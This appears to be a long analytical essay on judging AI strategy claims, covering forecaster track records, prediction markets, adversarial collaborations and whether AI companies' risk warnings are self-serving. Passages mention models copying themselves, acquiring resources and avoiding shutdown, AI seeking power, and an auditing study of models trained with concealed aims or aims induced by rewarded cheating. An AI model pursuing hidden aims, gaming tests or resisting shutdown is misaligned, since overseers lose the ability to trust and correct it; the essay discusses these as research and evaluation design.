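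Events then moved faster than the group expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues interpreted a METR estimate as showing that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the original scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 percent chance. They now expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they call for a pause. Their record is a good reason to take their dates seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a pause would work.

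Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes even the record on capabilities. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he calculates that their AI completes tasks with 80 percent reliability only when the tasks are more than a hundred times shorter than *AI 2027* projected. Real work is messier than benchmarks, so the two scorings need not contradict each other, but a forecast's score depends heavily on the measure used.

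Prominent sceptics have mixed records too. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to grade 2,218 claims from the newsletter of Marcus, a cognitive scientist. Up to March 2026, he was right more often than wrong, and he did best on specific technical criticisms. Marcus criticises the companies that make Claude and ChatGPT, which makes the favourable result more believable.

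But when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make great advances in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. That mistake matters more for strategy than many correct remarks about flaws in existing products, because plans for governing AI depend on how fast it improves.

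How reliable AI company leaders look as forecasters depends on who chooses the forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" predictions about AI and counts one of the five settled ones as correct. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd is more generous because he considers how late a prediction came true. He found that when leaders said something would happen in six months, assuming six to 18 months would have worked well. Todd's approach is more useful for deciding how soon to prepare, though the ledger is a better guide to whether to believe a particular date.

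Even a complete record is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the questions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review led by an investor in AI companies, has graded 59 of its predictions from 2018 to 2024 as 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. Guessing would produce about the same share of hits if each event had an even chance, but most of the predictions were of unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing. A forecaster could have scored higher by predicting every year that nothing unusual would happen.

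A failed forecast can also weaken one part of a strategy without affecting the rest. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, who now runs an investment fund, predicted human-level AI by 2027 and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. It counts three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the rest as undecided. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade. If China can obtain strong models without stealing them, guarding American secrets will achieve less than Aschenbrenner supposed.

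### Grantmakers' forecasts

Grantmakers can also score their own forecasts. Open Philanthropy's staff often estimate the probability of a grant's outcomes, such as the grantee reaching a milestone within a year. In 2022 the organisation published results for more than 700 of these forecasts. The average Brier score was about 0.22, only a little better than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, however.

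Few funders publish anything like this, and Open Philanthropy deserves credit for it. But a grantee can hire the planned staff and publish the planned papers without making AI any safer, so the scores provide little evidence about whether Open Philanthropy funded the right work.

The organisation also paid for forecasts by outsiders. In 2019 it commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). The questions didn't test the organisation's grantmaking.

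### Prediction markets

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests a probability of roughly 30 percent. Every trader has a stake, but traders who push the price away from the event's true probability can expect to lose money to those who correct it. An AI company's spokesman doesn't lose money this way for being wrong.

The markets have grown quickly. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes a business worth billions of dollars, and met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on one exchange in seven months. A study of about a million resolved questions and contracts found that forecasts on four platforms generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some areas where the consequences were large (summarised in EconoTimes, 2026: *Study Finds Collective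 Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*).

Evidence on whether traders can manipulate prediction markets is mixed. In a laboratory experiment by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006), some traders earned more if the price ended high. Prices stayed about as accurate as before because the other traders allowed for this incentive. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025) moved prices at random in 817 real online markets, and the effects were still visible 60 days later, though busier markets recovered better. Markets on alignment questions tend to have few traders, so a company or campaign group could probably move one cheaply and then quote the price as independent evidence.

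Insiders create a different problem. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Such trades can make prices more accurate because they reflect what the insider knows. But they also give employees a new stake in events they can influence, such as a release date, and drive away outsiders who expect to lose.

Prediction markets are least useful for the largest risks. Nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, so a trader who thinks it likely has no reason to bet on it. Bets that take decades to pay out also tie up money that could earn interest elsewhere.

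### Forecasts about policies

A *conditional market* estimates how likely one event is if another happens, and refunds the bets if that other event doesn't happen. Such markets could help test strategy claims by estimating the chance of disaster with and without a pause, but the estimates would show how the two are correlated, not what the pause causes. Alexander (2026) gives an election example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A bad economy could help the Democrats win in 2026 and then continue into 2027, so a market would link their victory with a bad economy even if they did nothing to cause it.

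The error can reverse the right answer. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a frightening near miss with AI, which would make a pause much more likely:

| | After a near miss | No near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 80% | 5% |
| Chance of disaster without a pause | 30% | 4% |
| Chance of disaster with a pause | 20% | 2% |

A pause reduces the danger whether or not there has been a near miss. But most pauses would follow a near miss, so accurate market prices would imply a 16 percent chance of disaster if there is a pause and 5 percent if there isn't. An opponent of the pause could quote both prices honestly and still mislead people into thinking that a pause increases the danger.

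Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could allow for many such background conditions at once. They now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but about a year ago they did worse on conditional ones, and like the humans they have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing them on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has his own reasons to stress that forecasters underestimate AI progress, though Todd's figures support him.

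A funder could more simply draw lots among the proposals it finds hardest to choose between. Because the draw alone would decide who gets the money, forecasts of what each team will achieve if it wins or loses would be about the effect of the money.

### Turning a strategy claim into questions

The claim that safety researchers do most good inside frontier AI companies will never resolve as it stands. But the Anthropic researcher who makes it must believe something about how such jobs help, and some of that is testable. She and a doubter could each give probabilities for events by the end of 2028:

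| Event | If she is right | If the doubter is right | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publicly delays a model because of its own safety team's findings | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Two rivals adopt a safety method that Anthropic developed | 50% | 25% | 2 | 0.67 |
| At least 80% of safety staff hired in 2026 and still at the company work on safety | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 0.6 |

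If the first and third events happen and the second doesn't, the combined ratio is 3 × 0.67 × 1.4, or 2.8, provided the events are independent given who is right. A listener who began at even odds should move to 74 percent. The listener still wouldn't know what those researchers could have achieved at a government institute, so a comparison requires matching questions about work there. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for questions of this kind with people who disagree about AI risk.

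A forecast needs careful wording, because people may otherwise be unsure whether an event fulfils it. The institute's panel had to forecast when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them. A forecaster in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) had predicted that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. He thought AI had plainly proved him wrong, then found the case more ambiguous. The Anthropic researcher and the doubter should therefore agree in advance what counts as a delay, and name someone with no stake to judge whether one has occurred.

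Interested sources should also publish all their forecasts when they make them. Someone who makes twenty bold predictions privately can later show only the three that came true. When an interested source mentions a forecast she got right, a listener can ask to see the others she made that year.

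## Can opponents settle a dispute by designing the test together?

Forecasts test claims only against events that would have happened anyway. Two people who disagree can also run an *adversarial collaboration*, a study they design together so that both accept it as fair, agreeing beforehand what each result would show. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea as an alternative to the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder, in which hardly anyone admits a mistake.

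### The procedure

The work has five steps, and each one blocks some of the ways in which a stake can bias research:

| Step | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State each position in words its holder accepts | Attacking a weak version of the other side | Nobody speaks for a third view |
| Find the cruxes | Arguing over points that would change nobody's mind | People misjudge what would change their minds |
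| Agree on a test and on what each result would mean | Choosing an easy comparison, or explaining a bad result away | Both sides settle for a test that threatens neither |
| Appoint a neutral arbiter | Either side controlling the data | The arbiter has a stake too |
| Publish whatever comes out | Hiding a defeat | Each side describes the result differently elsewhere |

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a disputant's mind on the main issue. Some disagreements contain no crux that an experiment could settle. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on how guests of the Lex Fridman podcast argue about AI risk, sorts their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Tests can help with the factual and causal premises. People can resolve disagreements about definitions just by talking, and probably no experiment will resolve disagreements about moral premises.

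Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman published a protocol in 2001 that takes into account people's reluctance to lose. The arbiter writes down beforehand how each side would interpret an unwelcome result. Everyone accepts that the first study will be inconclusive, so each side may propose another after seeing the data. The arbiter keeps the data and can publish even if one side withdraws.

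### What happened when scientists tried it

Hertwig and Kahneman's dispute was about Linda, an imaginary woman with a history of political activism. Many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error came partly from how people understood the word "and", and that it would disappear if the question asked how many of 100 such women fitted each description. Kahneman disagreed, and Mellers arbitrated. The results depended on the exact wording, and the two men still disagreed about how to interpret them.

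Kahneman's later collaboration with Matthew Killingsworth went better. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth, with Mellers again as arbiter, reanalysed Killingsworth's data and published the result in 2023. Happiness stopped rising at around $100,000 for roughly the unhappiest fifth of people. It kept rising for everyone else, and rose faster among the happiest. The 2010 questions detected misery well but didn't distinguish happy people from very happy ones, so Kahneman had found a real pattern and described it too broadly. It helped that the dispute was about a single curve and that the data already existed.

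A much larger project compared two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a leading part. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly a system's parts affect one another, and locates it mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions, and a neutral group, the Cogitate Consortium, recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, challenged both theories. The burst of activity that workspace theory predicted at the front of the brain when an image disappeared was mostly absent. The researchers also didn't find the lasting synchrony between areas at the back that integrated information theory predicted.

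Neither side gave up. Supporters of each theory added comments to the article explaining why their theory had survived. An agreement about what a result would mean also doesn't bind people who weren't part of it. After the first results came out in 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, and some of them had theories of their own to defend.

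A related project suggests another reason why such tests settle so little. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains that a joint experiment needs a prediction from every theory, including those that don't directly address the question. Some theories need extra assumptions to produce a prediction, and their supporters have little confidence in it. If the prediction fails, they can drop the extra assumptions and keep the theory.

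Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third reported that someone had changed their beliefs, a quarter said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. Most rated the work better than their other research, and 27 would do it again. But none said the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough. Some were probably fooling themselves, since results that favour one side must count against the other. Tetlock and Clark have long promoted the method, which makes this unflattering finding easier to believe.

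The three arbiters could see what each team would have done alone, and how those choices could lead to confident and contradictory results. Preventing two misleading papers is useful even if neither team changes its mind.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction after the 2022 forecasting tournament, and some readers blamed shallow discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute that tested this explanation. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

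The institute paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

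| Median estimate | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Little of even this small change came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well, because in a survey at the end each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. But the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned experts from DeepMind, a British government agency and Open Philanthropy, while the concerned group had no equivalent course in scepticism. The project is therefore better evidence that sceptics stay sceptical after hearing the case for concern than that concerned people stay concerned after hearing the case for scepticism.

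### The cruxes they found

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute turned the best into questions that would mostly resolve by 2030. Each participant estimated how likely an event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then work out how much closer two people should expect their catastrophe estimates to be once they knew whether the event had happened.

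The best crux was whether METR or a similar group of evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and one concerned participant put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found these abilities, the sceptic's estimate would barely change and the concerned participant's would rise to 30.5 percent, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, the concerned participant's estimate would drop to 19.4 percent, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Both thought the second outcome more likely. On average, they should expect the gap to shrink by about one point, or 5 percent of their disagreement.

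The researchers repeated this for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The last column gives the result for the median pair:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the abilities described above | 25% | 1% | −5.4% |
| A robot builds a complicated model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | −2.8% |
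| Major powers go to war with each other | 11.5% | 2% | −2.1% |
| Developers disable a costly AI because it sought power | 30% | 5% | −2.0% |
| The computing needed for a top benchmark result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | −1.4% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | −0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | +10.3% |

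With only 22 participants, much of this ranking could be chance. The percentages also can't simply be added up, because the events are related.

The last row shows that a test is no use to someone who doesn't trust the judge. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The same thing happened with a question about whether someone would find a theoretical solution to alignment, which a panel chosen by the concerned side would decide.

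Progress in AI's abilities turned out to be a weak crux. The concerned group gave a 10 percent chance, and the sceptics 20 percent, that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and neither group expected such a result to change its view of the risk much. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, so both groups were too cautious about mathematics, but by their own account this is weak evidence about who is right on extinction.

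People's statements about what would change their minds were also unreliable. Concerned participants mostly said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of them later lowered their estimates because of the political reaction to AI. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37 percent if AI killed people in two incidents of increasing size. After about an hour's thought, the median estimate was 17 percent.

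### What the lack of movement means

The two medians started 333-fold apart in odds and ended about 208-fold apart. A sceptic at 0.1 percent would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to reach 25 percent, and conversation rarely provides evidence that strong. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's current opinions cannot go on disagreeing, but these two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics began with how slowly the world usually changes and how many things would have to go wrong. The concerned group began with what has happened to other species since humans arrived, and trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

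Much of the dispute was about timing. The groups put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at 90 and 88 percent. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

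Stakes might also have kept the groups from agreeing. The concerned participants included people who work on AI safety, and the sceptics had already committed to low estimates in the tournament. Each group also said that the most informative event by 2030 would be a change of mind among people like themselves, which could be loyalty or a sensible view of whose judgement to trust. We can't tell from the lack of movement whether stakes were responsible, because people with honest but different starting points would have behaved in much the same way. I think differences in worldview explain most of the disagreement, mainly because the superforecasters had no obvious financial reason to play down the risk.

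It would have helped if the institute had also recruited a third group of people who knew as much about AI but had no job in the field and no published forecast, and had given them the same reading and the same calls. If they had ended up spread between the two camps, that would suggest the evidence leaves a lot of room for judgement. If nearly all of them had joined one camp, the other would have needed to explain why they did.

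Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants and much of the sceptics' reading. Its researchers would also have helped to judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. There is little sign that this biased the findings, since the result can't have pleased a funder hoping to see sceptics persuaded, but a neutral arbiter would have been better.

### Opponents on AI strategy

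The most prominent joint statement since then is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in 2025. It followed two rival pieces from April of that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In the essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. The joint statement lists eleven points on which they and three of the scenario's authors agreed.

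At a two-day workshop in July 2025, participants from both sides had looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. In the statement, the two sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that independent auditors should test frontier models, that whistleblowers need better protection, and that a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous. These points are more persuasive coming from both sides because each has a reputational stake in the other being wrong. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together and wrote the first draft, also had a stake, since he works at Anthropic.

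Opponents can also be wrong together. In the statement, all five authors expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By September 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, so if mathematics counts as science, they were too cautious.

They also promised to develop measurements that would show which of their two futures was arriving. In May 2026, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, introduced CRUX, a project that tests AI on long, messy, real-world tasks. Narayanan is one of the paper's 18 authors, but nobody who wrote *AI 2027* is. CRUX may well produce good evidence, but it isn't a test that both sides designed.

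The two sides disagree most about whether AI will soon take over AI research, and another new method could serve as a joint test of that question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes "shadow evaluations", in which researchers give an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to review what it produces. The authors know the question thoroughly after months of work, but they may be reluctant to conclude that an AI has matched them. The two sides could add a reviewer from each side and agree beforehand how many acceptable papers would count as a surprise.

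### A test for a disputed alignment agenda

Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend on catching deceptive AI models. An interpretability team wants the grant and says its tools reveal hidden aims that ordinary testing misses. A rival group, which tests models only by watching how they behave, says the tools add little and the money should go to its own work.

There is a precedent for testing this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with a concealed aim and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed could only query the model, without access to its internals or training data. But Anthropic ran the exercise itself, on one model. The two rivals could agree on something larger:

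- A government safety institute trains 200 pairs of models. The two models in a pair are alike except that one has a hidden harmful aim.
- Ten teams of auditors have to say which model in each pair has it. Each team judges 20 pairs using only behavioural tests, and 20 others with the interpretability tools as well, so every pair gets one verdict of each kind.
- Both sides get the same time and computing power to prepare their methods and train the auditors. Otherwise the tools might win only because someone neglected the alternative, as in some psychotherapy trials.
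- The institute holds the answers and publishes all the results.

The interpretability team predicts that auditors will be right 85 percent of the time with the tools and 65 percent without them. The rivals predict 65 percent either way. Both agree that if the tools improve accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, the rivals will publicly support giving the money to interpretability, and otherwise the interpretability team will publicly support giving it to behavioural testing. If the verdicts are independent, the side whose prediction was right would lose less than 2 percent of the time.

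The rivals might object that aims planted by researchers are easier to find than those that arise by accident. The institute could therefore produce the aim indirectly in half the pairs, by rewarding a model for test scores that it can raise by cheating. The two sides would also have to decide beforehand whether success on the planted aims alone would be enough.

A MIRI researcher might expect the tools to pass this test and still think they will fail against a model much cleverer than its auditors. In that case a pass wouldn't change her mind, so she shouldn't sign the agreement. It is better to find this out before spending money on the test.

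### Who refuses, and what no test can reach

People who agree to work with an opponent are unusual. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 scholars, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Isch and colleagues suspect that researchers who doubt their own theories are especially likely to avoid working with opponents. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise chose people it expected to be cooperative, and the most outspoken people on AI strategy might have changed their views even less than those participants did.

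One remedy is to recruit a theory's less prominent supporters, who understand it but have less to lose. A stronger one is for funders to reserve part of a grant for groups that accept a fair test. A group confident in its agenda should usually accept, but refusal is only weak evidence against it, since a small team may not have months to spare.

Disputes about values are harder to settle this way. No experiment can determine how much a present benefit should count against a small chance of extinction, or whether a company's influence over its rivals makes up for its part in the race. Disputes about long-run effects are nearly as difficult, as the 5 percent for the best crux shows. But opponents can sometimes agree on what to do without settling such questions. One sceptic in the project said that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity and a 25 percent chance were both "too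 damn high", and so called for the same policies.

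## Are AI companies' warnings about their own products self-serving?

A company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be speaking against its interest, and a speaker's bias is no reason to discount statements of that kind. But many critics deny that the warnings hurt AI companies at all. They say the warnings help companies sell products, distract the public or win rules that keep rivals out. If they are right, a warning from Anthropic deserves about as much trust as an advertisement.

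The dispute grew throughout 2026. In January Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay warning, as Axios reported, of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless governments and companies acted quickly. Quartz wrote that it also read as "a positioning statement". In June his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules modelled on American aviation safety. Outside testers would check every model trained above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for the proposal.

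David Sacks, a venture investor and formerly President Trump's AI adviser, called Amodei's strategy *regulatory capture*, meaning regulation shaped to serve the firms it regulates. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks compared the proposed agency to the DMV, where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected it to delay approval of new models while China went ahead.

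On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Four days later Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and told CBS News that the speed of progress was a "warning sign" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). His new plan would place outside evaluators inside every frontier company, commit companies in democratic countries to common rules, and seek an agreement with China (summarised in Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed within hours (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*).

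### What each alleged motive predicts

The critics have three different motives in mind, and each predicts something different:

| Motive | How a warning would help the company | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | Customers and investors think the product is powerful | More alarm in public than in private, and none about the company's own failings |
| Distraction | People forget about present harms | Talk of extinction in place of talk about jobs, fraud or electricity prices |
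| Capture | New rules burden competitors more than the company | Proposals that cost small firms the most |

The Associated Press article *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), carried by Fortune, mentions sceptics who see the warnings as hype meant to make AI products seem all-powerful. Trent writes that existential risk is Anthropic's marketing department. The timing fits this view, since Amodei's September essay came about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

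Statements by Anthropic's staff fit the hype explanation less well. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company. He said Coxon was right, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Customers may like to hear that a product is powerful, but they are unlikely to want to hear that its makers don't know how to control the next one. Coxon also said that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private, according to the thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If the warnings were hype, we would expect the opposite, though this evidence rests on his word and that of the colleagues who backed him.

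Even the critics disagree about whether the warnings help business. The investor Gavin Baker complained on Sacks's podcast that Amodei had turned the public against AI and fed opposition to new data centres. Anthropic's sales have not obviously suffered. Kahn gives its annual revenue rate as $65 billion in August, up from $47 billion in May. But this growth is poor evidence for either view, because a coding tool that works well would sell regardless of what the chief executive said about extinction.

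The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that vague talk of extinction serves as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. This is a poor explanation of Amodei's motives. His June essay discusses unemployment and state surveillance at length, suggests taxing AI companies to pay for a basic income, and says they should cover the rises in electricity prices that their data centres cause. A company trying to distract people from these problems would not bring them up. The essay could still distract readers from them, because journalists choose which part to put in the headline.

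### Would the rules shut out smaller rivals?

Regulatory capture is the hardest charge to dismiss. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the tests and paperwork, that limits on freely available models would push their users towards companies like Anthropic, and that the chip export controls Amodei favours have led China to build a stronger chip industry of its own. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) similarly blames fear of superintelligence for making the industry more concentrated and less transparent.

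Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He pointed out that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models.

A made-up example shows the limits of that answer. Suppose compliance costs any company $20 million a year. Anthropic would pay 0.03 percent of its revenue, a company with $1 billion in revenue would pay 2 percent, and a start-up with $50 million would pay 40 percent. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing, and Miller's worry about ten-person firms no longer applies. But the billion-dollar company still pays about 65 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic does, and it is more likely than the start-up to become a serious rival.

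A regulator can order Anthropic to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it can't recall an *open-weights* model, which anyone can download, once thousands of people have copied it. The regulator would therefore have to be stricter with open-weights models before release. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for them. A legislator can check whether his proposal would do so by reading its wording, without deciding how far to trust him.

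Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks every one of his proposals benefits Anthropic. The government would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at the company would stay independent. He has seen entry-level Anthropic jobs advertised at around $400,000 a year, and expects evaluators earning a fifth of that to end up applying for one. There is some support for this worry in the record of stock analysts who flattered banks they might later work for.

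Sacks and Karpf therefore agree that the rules would help Anthropic, but Sacks wants weaker rules and Karpf wants tougher, government-enforced ones. A listener can't tell which of them is right just from knowing that a rule benefits Anthropic. Kahn makes the same point with restaurants. Large chains cope with food safety rules more easily than family businesses do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules than without them.

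### Do experts outside the companies share the worry?

In October, Alexander (2026) replied to the critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that all three stories are clearly false. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he has a reputational stake in people taking the danger seriously.

He argues first that experts with no company ties worry just as much. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He adds that 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority.

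The 2023 wave of the same survey asked almost identical questions and found slightly less alarm. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for one of the plainest wordings. "Over half" therefore describes the 2023 researchers only on the wording that produced the highest figure. On the other wordings, Alexander's claim requires opinion to have shifted within a year. His argument doesn't depend on the difference, because even 38 percent is far too many people for companies to have invented the worry.

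The comparison most relevant to his point is between researchers in industry and in universities. If company money were causing the worry, industry researchers should worry more than university researchers. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says that both groups gave a median of at least 5 percent in 2023. The median was also 5 percent among people who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines, which makes it unlikely that safety enthusiasts produced the result by answering in large numbers, but also means that many of the answers were quick guesses.

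In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues report asking 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 what one thing about AI most worried them. Only 3 percent named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment and control, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. This seems to contradict Alexander, but the two surveys asked different questions. Someone can put the risk of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Together, the results suggest that many researchers think a catastrophe is possible but few make it their main concern.

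O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. People who earn their living from AI have an obvious reason to think so. If the industry is spreading fear to sell its products, most of its researchers don't seem to be taking part.

Both survey teams have a stake. O'Donovan's team wants policymakers to concentrate on harms the public already cares about, and criticises Grace's team for its links to an organisation focused on existential risk. Grace replies that 15 percent of the people she contacted took part, compared with 4 percent in the rival survey, though O'Donovan's team counts differently and puts its own rate at 7.6 percent. Grace also says that funding for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. That is only partly reassuring, since funding may be easy to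 find because funders share the worry about existential risk.

A survey's results can depend more on who answers it than on who pays for it. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or something similar at around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop frontier development. The same caution applies here, because a sample of people who publish on safety would be more likely to produce that result than a sample of the whole field.

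Experts who fear catastrophe often fear ordinary harms too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that five risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome even if governments and companies took practical precautions. The five included environmental harm and unemployment as well as dangerous capabilities and weapons. "Catastrophic" here includes outcomes much less severe than extinction, so the figures aren't comparable with Grace's.

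Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks and both began warning of catastrophe in 2023. He says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had only just left Google. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried about catastrophe.

These experts are less independent of one another than they appear. Alexander cites Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near future. But Christiano and Amodei once made up OpenAI's whole safety team, and they wrote a well-known paper on the subject together. They probably learned many of their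 beliefs from each other, so Christiano's agreement is weaker evidence than a stranger's would be. The thousands of researchers in the surveys are more independent, but most of them have never worked on a frontier model.

Even so, Alexander's first argument supports most of his case. A listener who ignored everyone who has ever worked for an AI company would still have good reason to take the danger seriously.

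### Early sincerity and later bias

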